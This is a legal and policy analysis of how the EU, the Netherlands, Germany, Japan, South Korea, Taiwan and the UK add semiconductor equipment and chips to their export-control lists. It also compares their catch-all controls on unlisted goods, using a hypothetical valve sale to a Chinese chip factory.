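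On balance, the Commission's reading is defensible for items that the Arrangement considered and Russia blocked. Commitments to control those items are connected to the Arrangement's work, and nearly all its members may have supported them. The reading would be much harder to defend for a product that nobody had proposed there.

A member state is unlikely to challenge the listing in court, since all 27 accepted the commitments. A company that lost a sale could argue before its national court that the listing was invalid, and that court could refer the question to the Court of Justice. If the company won, member states could keep the controls by putting the same items on their national lists under Article 9, though the controls would then be less uniform.

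Allen and Goldston wrote in March 2025 that the EU could not itself require controls on semiconductor technology. This matched the practice at the time but is now out of date. The member states and the Commission have since begun to interpret Article 17 differently, although its text has not changed, much as allied governments reinterpreted their own laws after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

In practice, the new method requires agreement among 27 countries instead of 42, so a single member state could still block an addition. The Commission acted on commitments that every member state had accepted, and its legal argument would have been weaker if even one had refused. BIS, by contrast, can add an entry to the US list without any other government's consent.

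### The 2026 additions and the review of the Regulation

The Commission's power to amend the list ran for five years from 9 September 2021. It renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. Article 18 also required the Commission to report on its use of the power by December 2025. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) is dated 24 July 2026, after both that deadline and the deadline for opposing renewal. The Parliament and the Council therefore did not have the report when they could still have objected. The delay probably has no legal effect, because renewal depends only on whether either institution objects. In the report, the Commission presents the 2025 additions as a normal use of its power, alongside updates that follow regime decisions.

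The Commission announced further additions to the series on 14 September 2026, and Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 took effect on 20 November. According to *Check your material master*, a guide from the export software company AEB, the additions to entry 3B501 include equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for EUV lithography and masks, and for cleaning single wafers. The Commission also expanded the list of integrated circuits in 3A501.

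As the common list grows, some governments need their national lists less. Denmark withdrew its list in March 2026 (Lester 2026, *Denmark adopts EU export control list and withdraws national control list*). Others have kept theirs, and the Commission's July 2026 compilation contains lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland (Lester 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). Spain's list includes equipment for making and inspecting chips, and Finland's covers high-performance processors.

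The Commission is also evaluating the whole Regulation, as Article 26(4) requires. The evaluation covers security, the burden on trade and whether exporters in different member states compete on equal terms, according to *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. A public consultation ended on 15 October 2026. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reported that the Commission thinks changes may be necessary to address new security threats and reduce paperwork. If the Commission proposes amendments, the Parliament and the Council could rewrite Article 17 to settle the doubt about it.

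### The Netherlands

The Netherlands used Article 9 to control exports of chipmaking equipment two years before the EU added that equipment to its common list. In Dutch law, the power comes from the Strategic Goods Decree, an order made under the General Customs Act. The decree allows the minister responsible for foreign trade to require licences for additional dual-use goods by ministerial regulation, without a new act of parliament.

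The minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the plan in a letter to parliament in March 2023. She gave three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence on others, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Keeping goods out of weapons fits easily within "public security" in Article 9. Whether avoiding strategic dependence also fits is debatable. Preserving technological leadership, taken alone, looks like industrial policy, and a court applying *Werner* might not accept it as a reason to restrict exports.

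The Regulation on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment followed in June 2023 and took effect on 1 September. It covered certain DUV lithography machines, equipment for depositing thin layers and growing crystals, EUV pellicles and the equipment to make them, and related software and technology.

EUV machines already needed a licence under the Wassenaar list, but ASML's best DUV machines did not. The reason lies in a formula. The Wassenaar entry covers a machine if its "minimum resolvable feature size", a measure of the smallest detail it can print, is 45 nanometres or less:

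minimum feature size = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how much light the lens gathers, and K is a constant that the rule sets. ASML's immersion DUV machines, which print through a thin layer of water, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. The Wassenaar formula sets K at 0.35, which gives a result of 50 nanometres and leaves the machines just outside the control. The Dutch regulation set K at 0.25, which lowers the result to 36 nanometres and brings the same machines under the control.

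This change alone would have covered older immersion machines too, so the Dutch added a test of how precisely a machine prints each layer of a chip over the last. The 2023 regulation covered machines with an alignment error, known as dedicated chuck overlay, of 1.50 nanometres or less. According to ASML, these were the NXT:2000i and later models.

Controlling these machines also gave the Dutch government power over individual sales. In January 2024 ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked a licence to ship two models, affecting a small number of customers in China.

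The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i stayed under US control until September 2024, when the Netherlands raised its limit for the alignment error to 2.40 nanometres, which brought both models under the Dutch rule. The minister published the change on 6 September and it took effect the next day, which is as fast as BIS acts.

A further extension, announced in January 2025 and in force from 1 April, added certain measuring and inspection equipment that chipmakers use to find defects and check that layers are aligned.

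In November 2025 the EU's common list, Annex I, began to cover part of this field, but the Netherlands kept a national list. According to Lester, the July 2026 version of the Dutch list still covered equipment for lithography, deposition, etching and metrology (the measurement of features on a chip). A national list can control only items that Annex I does not, and Annex I by then had entries for lithography, deposition and etching. The Dutch list must therefore cover machines in these categories that the common entries leave out. The national list seems to matter more in metrology. The only new EU entry for imaging or inspecting finished circuits at ordinary temperatures was for scanning electron microscopes, so much of the April 2025 extension probably remained under Dutch national control.

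For these remaining machines, a factory in China could still look for an equivalent from a supplier in another member state. That supplier would need a licence only if its own government had listed the item or used Article 10.

### Germany

Germany adds items under section 4 of its Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which allows the government to restrict foreign trade by ordinance in order to protect Germany's essential security interests, the peaceful coexistence of nations, its foreign relations, or public order and security. These grounds are close to those the Court accepted in *Werner*, which concerned an earlier version of the same statute.

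Section 4 also limits restrictions to what their purpose requires, and they must interfere as little as possible with economic freedom. They may affect existing contracts only if the purpose would otherwise be seriously at risk. A German toolmaker with a signed order from a Chinese customer can therefore argue that a new restriction should not apply to that order. An American toolmaker would find this argument harder to make, since BIS routinely applies new rules to existing orders.

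In July 2024 Germany used this power to add quantum computers, very low-temperature electronics and some chipmaking equipment to its national list. Many of the entries later reappeared in the 500 series with closely matching numbers:

| Item | German entry | EU entry |
|---|---|---|
| Dry etching equipment | 3B1901k | 3B501.k |
| Scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips | 3B1903 | 3B503 |
| Low-temperature wafer testing equipment | 3B1904 | 3B504 |
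| Software that recovers a chip's layout from microscope images | 3D1907 | 3D507 |
| Technology for gate-all-around transistors | 3E1905 | 3E505 |
| Quantum computers | 4A1906 | 4A506 |

The similarity suggests that governments had settled much of the wording before the Commission acted. Member states could not get these definitions approved in the Wassenaar Arrangement, so some adopted the text nationally first.

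The German entries are narrow. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the entry for dry etching machines covers a machine that meets either of two tests. The first is that it removes silicon germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon, which chipmakers need to form gate-all-around transistors. The second is that it has a pulsed power source, gas valves that switch in less than 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements. A machine with only 16 elements would not need a licence under the second test, however advanced its other parts were. The entry also exempts exports to a group of partner countries that includes the United States and Japan.

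The German list printed in May 2026 contains no entry for lithography machines or their optics, although Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that the United States was pressing Germany to have Zeiss stop shipping certain optical components to China.

Germany could have restricted Zeiss's exports of lithography optics without a new statute. The Wassenaar entry already covered components, including optics specially designed for EUV machines, so Zeiss needed a licence to export them and Germany could refuse it. For DUV optics, the government could have added a national entry under section 4 and notified it under Article 9. From October 2023, when the Commission published the Dutch list, Germany could also have used Article 10 if the Dutch entry covered components. Under that article, Zeiss would have needed a licence once the German authority informed it of a use of concern.

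Section 6 of the Act also lets the German authorities restrict an individual transaction without listing the goods, by issuing an administrative order to avert a danger to German security or foreign relations. Germany has reported section 6 to the Commission as one of its Article 9 measures. Section 6 suits a single shipment better than a lasting policy, because the authorities have to identify a danger in the particular case.

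German controls have much less effect on optics that Zeiss supplies to ASML, because these go to the Netherlands and transfers within the EU generally need no export licence. Germany cannot use Article 11 to require one, because ASML builds the optics into a larger machine, which counts as processing. The Dutch authorities decide whether ASML may export that machine. Germany can ask them to refuse if it believes its essential security interests are at stake, but the Dutch authorities can still grant the licence.

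## Who can add goods to the control list in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom each have their own control list, with no common list above it. In each, one main statute determines whether the government may control an item that no international regime has agreed to control.

| | Statute | Who lists an item | What the law requires |
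|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, Articles 25 and 48 | The Cabinet and the trade ministry | A threat to international peace and security |
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act, Article 19 | The trade ministry | A link to the international regimes or to "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation" |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act, Article 13 | The Ministry of Economic Affairs | A purpose of national security or international cooperation |
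| United Kingdom | Export Control Act 2002, sections 1, 2 and 5 | The Secretary of State | One of the purposes set out in the Act |

Only the South Korean statute makes a listing depend on what other governments have agreed.

### Japan: the ground of international peace and security

In 1987, US intelligence discovered that the Toshiba Machine Company was supplying the Soviet Union with milling machines for submarine propellers, in breach of CoCom's rules. According to Allen and Goldston, Japan responded with major amendments to the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which is still the basis of its export controls. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) administers the controls.

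Article 48 of Japan's *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (1949, English text from Japanese Law Translation) requires exporters to get permission from the Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry to send certain goods to certain regions if a Cabinet order identifies those exports as compromising "world peace and international security". Article 25 restricts technology for designing, making or using particular goods on the same ground. It applies when someone provides the technology abroad and, in some cases, when a resident of Japan passes it to a non-resident. Software counts as technology, so the ministry (METI) lists a chipmaking machine under Article 48 and a chip-design program under Article 25.

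Neither article mentions the Wassenaar Arrangement or requires any other country's agreement. The government can therefore list an item that no export control regime has discussed. The finding also concerns a whole category of goods, so officials do not have to show that a particular factory would misuse a particular machine.

The main limit is Article 47, which requires the government to allow exports "under the minimum level of restrictions" consistent with the purpose of the Act. This resembles the German duty to interfere as little as possible with economic freedom, but Article 47 contains no test for what the minimum is. A toolmaker challenging a listing would probably have to argue that the most advanced chipmaking machines have no real bearing on international security, which would be difficult given the military uses of advanced chips.

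Article 48(3) gives the minister a second power with much wider grounds, including the "sound development in foreign trade and the national economy". A Japanese minister who wants to preserve technological leadership could in principle cite the economy directly, while a Dutch minister has to justify that aim on public security grounds. METI has not needed this power for chipmaking equipment because the security ground in Article 48(1) was enough.

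### What METI can do without the Cabinet

METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) describes three layers of Japanese export control law. The Act provides the framework, two Cabinet orders specify the kinds of goods and technology that need a licence, and ministerial ordinances add the technical details.

In Japan, adding an entirely new kind of product to the control list requires a Cabinet order. If a Cabinet order already covers that kind of product, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) can add new models or types by ministerial ordinance. METI did this for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023, because Item 7 of the Cabinet's list already covered such equipment, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune.

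In 2025, Japan's Cabinet had to approve new control-list headings for very low-temperature refrigeration equipment and for certain silicon and germanium materials, according to METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order* (2025). METI's own ordinance was enough to add advanced chips, the computers that contain them and about a dozen kinds of chipmaking tool.

Neither step needs a vote in the Diet, Japan's parliament. The foreign minister may give METI an opinion on how it applies Articles 25 and 48 when this is particularly necessary for international security, but the Act gives the minister no veto.

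Japan's control list has no separate part for national additions. METI's slides match most of the numbered items to one of the multilateral export control regimes, and Item 7 falls under Wassenaar. An entry that Japan added to Item 7 on its own therefore looks the same as one agreed by Wassenaar's 42 member states. The EU list marks entries added outside the regimes with a 5 in the code.

### The timetable and the emergency brake

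METI is slower than its American counterpart because it consults first. It usually publishes a draft, takes comments for about 30 days, issues the final text and gives companies two months to prepare. It allowed three months for the changes of November 2025. CISTEC's *２０２５年度定例のリスト改正等について* (2025), a commentary from the non-governmental body that supports Japan's export controls, suggests that METI wanted to avoid a start date over the New Year.

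In 2023 the process took just under four months. METI published its draft on 31 March, took comments until 29 April, issued the ordinance on 23 May and put it into force on 23 July. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose sharply in June and July, almost all of which fell within the two months' notice.

Article 51 might have shortened that gap. If the minister finds a "particularly urgent need", METI can name items or destinations and suspend shipments for up to one month by ministerial order. A suspension in June 2023 would have covered about half of the notice period. The article does not state whether METI may follow one suspension with another. The government had also just spent a month consulting on the same controls, so it might have struggled to show that the need was urgent.

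### The 23 types of equipment

The 2023 ordinance covered most stages of making a chip. Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*, sorts the 23 types as follows:

| Stage | Number of types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Tools that lay down cobalt, tungsten, molybdenum or ruthenium, and tools that build a film one layer of atoms at a time |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion DUV machines, machines that coat and develop wafers for EUV, and EUV pellicles |
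| Etching | 3 | Tools for three-dimensional transistors and for deep, narrow holes |
| Cleaning | 3 | Tools that remove impurities in a vacuum |
| Heat treatment | 1 | Tools that remove voids from thin films |
| Inspection | 1 | Tools that check EUV masks for defects |

The entry for immersion DUV machines matters because the Japanese company Nikon competes with the Dutch company ASML in that market. Without the entry, a Chinese chipmaker that was refused an ASML machine could have ordered one from Nikon.

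Japan publicly explained its new controls differently from the United States. Hideki Tomoshige's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, published by CSIS, reports that the government said it was not aligning itself with the US measures of October 2022. According to Hamamoto, the minister presented the controls as a complement to the Wassenaar Arrangement. This explanation suits the statute, because a rule to stop military use of a technology fits easily within the ground of international peace and security. A rule meant to keep the United States ahead of China in AI would be harder to defend.

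The licence requirement applies to every destination, but the paperwork varies by destination. When METI issued the ordinance, Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported that exports to China would need individual permission, while 42 countries and regions, including South Korea and Taiwan, would have a simpler procedure.

### Japan's additions since 2023

In September 2024, Japan listed certain scanning electron microscopes and technology for gate-all-around transistors, two months after Germany put the same two kinds of item on its national list. Baker McKenzie's *Japan updates Listed Controlled Items to include sensitive items* reports that Japan also revised thresholds for chipmaking equipment to ensure "a level playing field" in light of other countries' controls. That is a commercial reason, though it doesn't rule out a security reason as well.

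METI announced a larger set of additions in January 2025 and put them into force on 28 May. Newspapers counted 21 items, a figure that METI's documents do not use. METI's *外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令等（重要・新興品目等）の改正の概要について* (2025), its outline of the changes, includes these:

- advanced chips, and computers that contain them
- nanoimprint lithography machines, which press a pattern into the wafer's coating
- equipment for upgrading existing lithography machines
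- etching tools that make vertical connections through silicon
- tools that find defects on wafers or measure how well a chip's layers line up
- EUV masks
- software for designing packages of several chips, and for calculating the patterns on masks

The entry for upgrade equipment closes a possible loophole in the 2023 controls, since a factory could otherwise buy an older lithography machine that needed no licence and upgrade it later. The inspection and measuring tools are broadly similar to those the Netherlands began to control on 1 April, eight weeks earlier. In its outline, METI attributes the additions to "international coordination" and Japan's position as a responsible holder of technology, and says they are meant to prevent military use.

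The entry for chips covers only those that meet several conditions at once. *Japan's 2025 Advanced Semiconductor Export Control Amendment and All-Destination Licensing* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives one condition as a total processing performance of at least 6,000, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The chip must also be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting working memory. A designer could therefore keep a very fast processor outside the entry by slowing its connections. Nvidia designed chips around similar limits to sell in China after October 2022.

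When METI moved an item from a general bulk licence to a narrower one, it let exporters keep using the old licence for six months, until 28 November 2025.

The next change took effect on 14 February 2026 and concerned field-programmable logic devices, chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after purchase. Japan already controlled these chips when sold separately, but a company could build one into a larger product that was not on the list. The Cabinet therefore added modules, assemblies and equipment that contain such a chip.

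METI has described the origin of this control in two ways. *輸出貿易管理令の一部を改正する政令が閣議決定されました* (METI, 2025), which announced the Cabinet's decision, attributes all the new entries to regime agreements "and so on". For a seminar in Singapore the same month, METI divided them between items that followed a regime agreement and items that strengthened control of advanced technology. The programmable devices appear to belong to the second group, and Hamamoto states that Wassenaar had not agreed on the control. METI seems to prefer the language of the regimes even when it is acting outside them. The lack of an agreement has no legal effect, because Article 48 does not require one.

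By early November 2026, METI had added no more chip-related items to the control list. It took comments until 18 November on a package of proposed changes that would reword an entry for oscilloscopes, which display electrical signals.

### What a Japanese court did with a regime's text

An international regime can still influence the meaning of an entry on Japan's control list, as a case about spray dryers shows. The ordinance on these machines, which can help produce biological weapons, used a Japanese word for sterilising. The Tokyo High Court held that it was reasonable to interpret the word in line with the Australia Group's agreement, from which the control came. METI then changed the word to "disinfect" and limited the entry to disinfection with chemicals, as its *外為法関連の制度改正について* (2025) explains.

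An exporter can use the same argument for any entry that Japan copied from a regime. It would not work for the 23 types of equipment, because no regime text covers them. A court would have to rely on the ordinance and METI's published interpretations, so METI has more control over the meaning of its own additions than over the meaning of entries it negotiated with other governments.

### South Korea before and after August 2024

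South Korea's trade ministry lists dual-use goods in annexes to a public notice, so it can change the list without a new act of parliament. It must act within Article 19 of the Foreign Trade Act, which authorises it to decide which goods need an export licence.

Until August 2024, South Korea's ministry could add goods to the control list only "in accordance with international export control regimes". Allen and Goldston read this to mean that it could add only items that members of the four regimes had adopted by consensus. On that reading, if Russia vetoed an item in the Wassenaar Arrangement, South Korea could not list it either.

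South Korea took some action outside the regimes even under the old wording. It joined the international export controls on Russia in March 2022, more than two years before the amendment, so it must have had some other power or read Article 19 more broadly than Allen and Goldston do.

On 21 August 2024, an amendment to South Korea's export control rules added the phrase "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation". The following month, the trade minister, Inkyo Cheong, said that economic security "requires more than unilateral action". Allen and Goldston conclude that the new text "potentially" allows South Korea to list items controlled by an ad hoc group of countries, citing the reported deal between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands as an example.

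Three words in the English translation determine whether such an informal agreement is enough. "Cooperation" is the easiest to satisfy because it suggests something looser than a regime. The four regimes are themselves informal, so the absence of a treaty should not matter.

The word "multilateral" is harder to satisfy. A promise between Seoul and Washington would be bilateral, and a Korean company could reasonably object to a listing based only on that. An agreement among three or four governments would probably suffice, but South Korea was not part of the reported 2023 deal. To rely on that deal, the ministry would have to argue that it can cooperate by adopting controls other governments have already agreed.

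The word "equivalent" is the hardest to interpret. It could mean equivalent in form, so that the ministry would need a group with regular meetings and a shared list, which the 2023 deal does not appear to have produced. It could also mean equivalent in purpose, in which case matching controls by several governments against the military use of a technology would be enough. The second reading is more persuasive, because the amendment would add little if it covered only bodies that closely resemble the existing regimes. But this is still an interpretation, and a court might want more evidence than a set of similar national rules.

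That evidence has become stronger since the amendment. In 2024 the ministry could have cited a reported deal and a few national lists. It can now cite the 500 series, which applies in 27 countries and which the United Kingdom has copied, and matching Japanese entries for electron microscopes and gate-all-around transistors. A Korean listing of those items would be fairly safe under all but the narrowest reading of Article 19. But if the United States were the only other country controlling high-bandwidth memory, the ministry would have no multilateral cooperation to justify listing it.

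The South Korean government had not used the new wording for chip technology by March 2025, and it is unclear whether it has since. It has commercial reasons to hesitate. About 60% of South Korea's chip exports went to customers in China in 2022, and SK Hynix and Samsung invested more than $20 billion in plants in Dalian and Xi'an in 2020 and 2021. However, adopting equivalent controls would exempt South Korean toolmakers from the licence requirement in the US equipment rule.

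South Korea also has a separate law on protected industrial technology, under which companies need approval to export any of 76 listed technologies.

### Taiwan: a list borrowed from the European Union

In Taiwan, the Ministry of Economic Affairs chooses which goods to control. Article 13 of the 1993 Foreign Trade Act gives it this power over what the statute calls "strategic high-tech commodities". The article's stated aims include protecting national security and carrying out international cooperation. Taiwan takes part in none of the multilateral export control regimes, so its law could hardly make control depend on membership. The ministry's International Trade Administration runs the system.

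Taiwan bases its main list of dual-use items on the EU's. This is practical because the EU has already combined the entries of all four regimes in one numbered document. Taiwan benefits from the regimes' negotiations, although it cannot attend them and has no say in them.

If Taiwan copies the 500 series along with the rest of the EU list, it will control those items too, and Article 13 gives exporters no ground to object that a regime has not approved them. Taiwan's choice of which list to copy therefore matters more than it did when Allen and Goldston described the system in March 2025.

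The ministry also makes its own separate lists for Iran, for North Korea, and for Russia and Belarus, and it requires licences for 12 categories of wafer-making equipment bound for China. Taiwan can therefore control goods beyond those it copies from elsewhere, and can choose different goods for different destinations.

Taiwan's power to add goods to its control list would matter most for finished chips. TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's advanced chips, but it is mainly US law that has kept them from Chinese buyers. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 to comply with US rules. In October 2024 *The Wire China* reported that TSMC had been making chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which passed them on to Huawei. If Taiwan's list had covered those chips, TSMC would have needed the Taiwanese government's permission to ship them to Sophgo, and officials could have asked who would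 use them. Listing the chips would have been consistent with the aims of Article 13.

### The United Kingdom since 2024

British ministers control exports under the Export Control Act 2002. Section 1 lets the Secretary of State by order restrict exports of any goods, and section 2 covers transfers of technology. Section 5 limits these powers to carrying out an international obligation, or controlling goods and technology that could have one of the harmful consequences listed in a schedule to the Act. These include damage to national security and to peace or stability in any region of the world.

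Under the second purpose, a minister can list a chipmaking tool because a foreign army could benefit from the chips, whether or not the members of Wassenaar or any other regime agree. The schedule does not list protecting British industry as a purpose, so the Act leaves less room for economic motives than Article 48(3) of the Japanese statute does.

The main instrument under the Act is the Export Control Order 2008. It contains the United Kingdom's own list of dual-use items, whose codes begin with PL. The country also kept the EU's dual-use regulation when it left the Union, and now amends its own version. Ministers can therefore add purely national entries to the Order and entries that follow the international numbering to the retained regulation.

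In 2024 the British government created entries PL9013 to PL9015 for emerging technologies. *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, a law-firm article reposted by EMSNow, reported that new regulations would replace them with a British version of the 500 series on 16 December 2025. According to the article, the British entries would probably match the EU's broadly but not exactly.

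The change of numbering simplifies matters for companies that sell from both the United Kingdom and the EU, but it does not oblige the British government to follow the EU. The United Kingdom needed only its own regulations to copy the series. The entries that the EU added in November 2026 do not become British law until ministers adopt them, so a machine for depositing ruthenium could need a licence in Germany some time before it needs one in Britain.

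### Which government has the freest hand

Suppose BIS adds a new type of measuring tool to the US list, and no other government controls it.

Japan could follow most easily. METI could probably add the tool under an existing heading by ministerial ordinance, citing the military value of the chips it helps make, and bring the control into force in about four months. The ministry has used this power repeatedly since 2023, so companies and courts have some idea of how it works.

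Taiwan comes close behind, since one ministry could list the tool and could do so for China alone. Its statute may be as permissive as Japan's, but Taiwan has mostly copied other governments' lists, and its legal power to list chip technology before they do has been tested less.

The United Kingdom ranks third by a small margin. A minister could list the tool without waiting for anyone else, but would have to connect it to one of the purposes in the 2002 Act and lay the regulations before Parliament. National security is such a broad purpose that the need to show a connection would rarely stop a determined government.

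South Korea would be the last to list the tool, because its ministry can do so only on the basis of multilateral cooperation, and one country's control does not qualify. The ministry would have to wait until several other governments had listed the tool, or persuade them to announce a joint control that it could adopt. It could then act by public notice.

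## Controls on unlisted goods and on named buyers

Chip factories need a steady supply of spare parts such as valves, pumps and seals, most of which are not on any control list. To restrict the unlisted parts, a government needs either a catch-all control, based on their use, or an end-user control, based on the buyer.

### How the EU catch-all works

An exporter can check a machine against a control list without knowing anything about the customer. A catch-all depends on what the exporter knows about the customer's plans, or on what its government has told it. Article 4 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*, covers unlisted dual-use goods that may be meant for one of these uses:

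- work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or on missiles that can carry them
- a military end-use, if the buyer's country or the destination is under an arms embargo
- parts for military goods that left a member state without a licence or in breach of one

Allied catch-all controls focus on weapons because governments took these controls from the international export control regimes. According to CSIS, the Missile Technology Control Regime requires its members to control unlisted items that may be intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement has a similar provision for military uses in countries under an arms embargo.

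Under Article 4, the exporter's duty depends on how much it knows:

| Exporter's position | Duty |
|---|---|
| The authority has informed it that the goods are or may be meant for one of these uses | It needs a licence |
| It is aware that the goods are meant for one of these uses | It must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
| It has grounds for suspecting such a use | It needs a licence, but only in member states that have adopted Article 4(3) |
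| It has no such information | It can ship the goods |

According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), 16 of the 27 member states had adopted the optional rule on suspicion by May 2026, though Belgium had adopted it only in part. The 16 included Italy, Austria and Finland, but not Germany, the Netherlands or France. A Dutch supplier that only suspects its customer of making weapons can therefore ship unless the Dutch authority intervenes. The US end-use rule is stricter on this point because its definition of "knowledge" includes having reason to know.

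A member state that imposes a licence requirement must tell its customs officers immediately. It also gives the other member states and the Commission details of the goods and the buyer, unless it considers the information too sensitive. The duty to consult a state that has refused an essentially identical sale applies here too, but a supplier in another state may not need to apply for a licence. If Germany refuses to let a company export a valve, a Polish company that knows nothing of the buyer's plans can still sell the same valve until the Polish authority tells it that it needs a licence.

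Article 5 sets up a similar system for unlisted cyber-surveillance goods that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Exporters need a licence if their authority has informed them of such a use, and must notify the authority if their own due diligence reveals one. Ten member states, again counting Belgium in part, also require a licence if the exporter suspects such a use. If all 27 member states agree that certain goods should need a licence, the Commission publishes a description of the goods and, where appropriate, the destinations.

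Article 5 goes beyond weapons but hardly affects chips, because it covers only goods "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". That could include a camera system built for secret monitoring, but not a general-purpose AI processor, even if the Chinese police planned to run facial recognition software on it.

### Whether China is under an arms embargo

The military part of Article 4 could restrict sales to Chinese arms makers only if China counts as a country under an arms embargo. In June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, European leaders meeting in Madrid condemned the repression and called for an end to military cooperation and arms sales. GRIP's *China*, a page by a Belgian peace research institute, describes the embargo as still active, although member states have never agreed on its scope.

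An embargo counts under Article 4 only if it meets the definition in Article 2(19), so a political embargo is not enough. It must come from a Council decision or common position, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), or a binding UN Security Council resolution. The Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *ieroču tirdzniecības aizliegums* ("arms trade ban") reproduces the Madrid text, which is headed "Declaration on China" and predates the EU treaty that created the Council's foreign policy decisions and common positions. Testimony from 2012, published by the USCC, a US congressional commission on China, calls the embargo a "non-legally binding, political declaration".

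The German government has drawn the same conclusion. *Runderlass Außenwirtschaft Nr. 2/2023* (2023), a circular from the economics ministry (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz), sorts embargoes by their legal origin. It puts China in a separate category and applies the military catch-all only to embargoes that come from the UN, a formal Council act or the OSCE. According to BAFA, the German licensing office, in an older guide, SPECTARIS's *Außenwirtschaftsverkehr mit Embargoländern*, the reason is that the China embargo does not rest on a "genuine" foreign policy decision. Germany instead enforces the embargo through licensing, approving exports of listed military goods to China only in exceptional cases.

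On this reading, a German company does not need a licence under Article 4 to sell an unlisted machine tool to a Chinese tank factory. The government could still block it with an individual order under national law, as noted in the circular, but would first have to know about the sale.

Whether the embargo counts under Article 2(19) depends on what kind of legal act imposed it, which is a question of EU law with the same answer for all 27 member states. Member states interpret the embargo's scope for themselves and disagree about which goods it covers, but that is a weak argument that each can also decide whether the embargo counts. A government can still take the embargo into account when it decides on a licence application, as the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) does.

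The Council could close this gap by adopting the China embargo as a formal decision, without amending the Dual-Use Regulation. But every member state's government would have to accept a new measure against China.

British law gives the opposite answer. Its definition also includes any destination that ministers have put in Parts 1 or 2 of a schedule to the Export Control Order 2008, so they could bring China under the catch-all without settling what the Madrid declaration meant. *NTE 2022/17* (2022), a notice from the Export Control Joint Unit, the British licensing authority, announced that ministers had added China, Hong Kong and Macau on 19 May 2022. The change did not widen the British arms embargo, which remained partial. According to the government's *Arms embargo on China*, it covers lethal weapons, military aircraft, ships and vehicles, and equipment for internal repression.

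### The British and Japanese catch-alls

In May 2022, Britain also extended its military catch-all to cover certain buyers. *Military end-use controls*, guidance that the British government updated in May 2026, calls this the "enhanced" control. It covers unlisted goods for the armed forces, police, security services or intelligence agencies of an embargoed destination, and for anyone involved in procurement, research, development or production on their behalf. The goods do not have to go into a weapon. Medical supplies and ordinary consumer goods are exempt. For the control to apply, the government must also conclude that the export could have one of the harmful consequences set out in the Export Control Act 2002, such as a threat to national security.

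The enhanced control applies only after the government informs the exporter. The minister promised this limit when she announced the plan (WorldECR, 2021). The government usually informs a company after the company applies for a licence or customs officers detain its shipment. The company cannot avoid the licence requirement by withdrawing its application, and it commits a crime if it tries to export the goods without a licence.

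Each letter covers specific goods and a specific end user, so it works like an entry on a buyer list that only one exporter can see. This lets the government act quickly and without publicly accusing a Chinese company. But the buyer can turn to another British supplier that has not received a letter. Chip design and manufacturing equipment is among the goods the government most often restricts this way.

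Japan's catch-all controls have separate rules for weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons. The strictest rules on conventional weapons apply to countries under a UN arms embargo, and China is not one of them. Until October 2025, a company selling unlisted goods to China needed a licence under the conventional-weapons rules only if the trade ministry, METI, had told it that one was required.

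Since 9 October 2025, Japanese exporters have had to make their own checks when they sell certain unlisted goods that METI considers easy to divert to military use. They may need a licence if they find that the buyer will use the goods for conventional weapons, or is involved in developing or making such weapons. METI can now also require a licence for sales to trusted partner countries, which previously fell outside the catch-all, if it suspects that the goods will be sent on elsewhere.

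### A valve for a commercial chip factory

Suppose a Chinese factory makes advanced-node chips for phone companies and orders a replacement valve for one of its deposition machines. The valve is not on any control list, and the factory has no military customers.

Under the US end-use rule, an American supplier needs a licence to ship a valve from the United States to a factory in China if the supplier knows that the factory makes advanced-node chips. The rule applies whoever the buyer is.

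A German supplier does not need a licence under Article 4, because phone chips are neither military goods nor weapons of mass destruction. This would still be true if Germany adopted the rule on suspicion, which lowers how much an exporter has to know but does not change the list of uses. British and Japanese suppliers are in much the same position, because their governments' catch-alls also require a link to weapons, armed forces or security services.

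The results differ more if the factory also makes chips for the Chinese armed forces:

| Supplier's country | Factory has only commercial customers | Factory also supplies the Chinese armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Germany | No licence needed | No licence needed under the military catch-all, because China does not count as embargoed |
| United Kingdom | No licence needed | Licence needed if the government informs the supplier |
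| Japan | No licence needed | Licence needed if METI informs the supplier, and possibly after the supplier's own checks if the valve is among the specified goods |

The British government could act even if the factory promised to use the valve only on its phone-chip line. Its guidance gives the example of a university laboratory that wants equipment for harmless research but shares what it has with teams working for the military. The government may require a licence because those teams might use the new equipment too.

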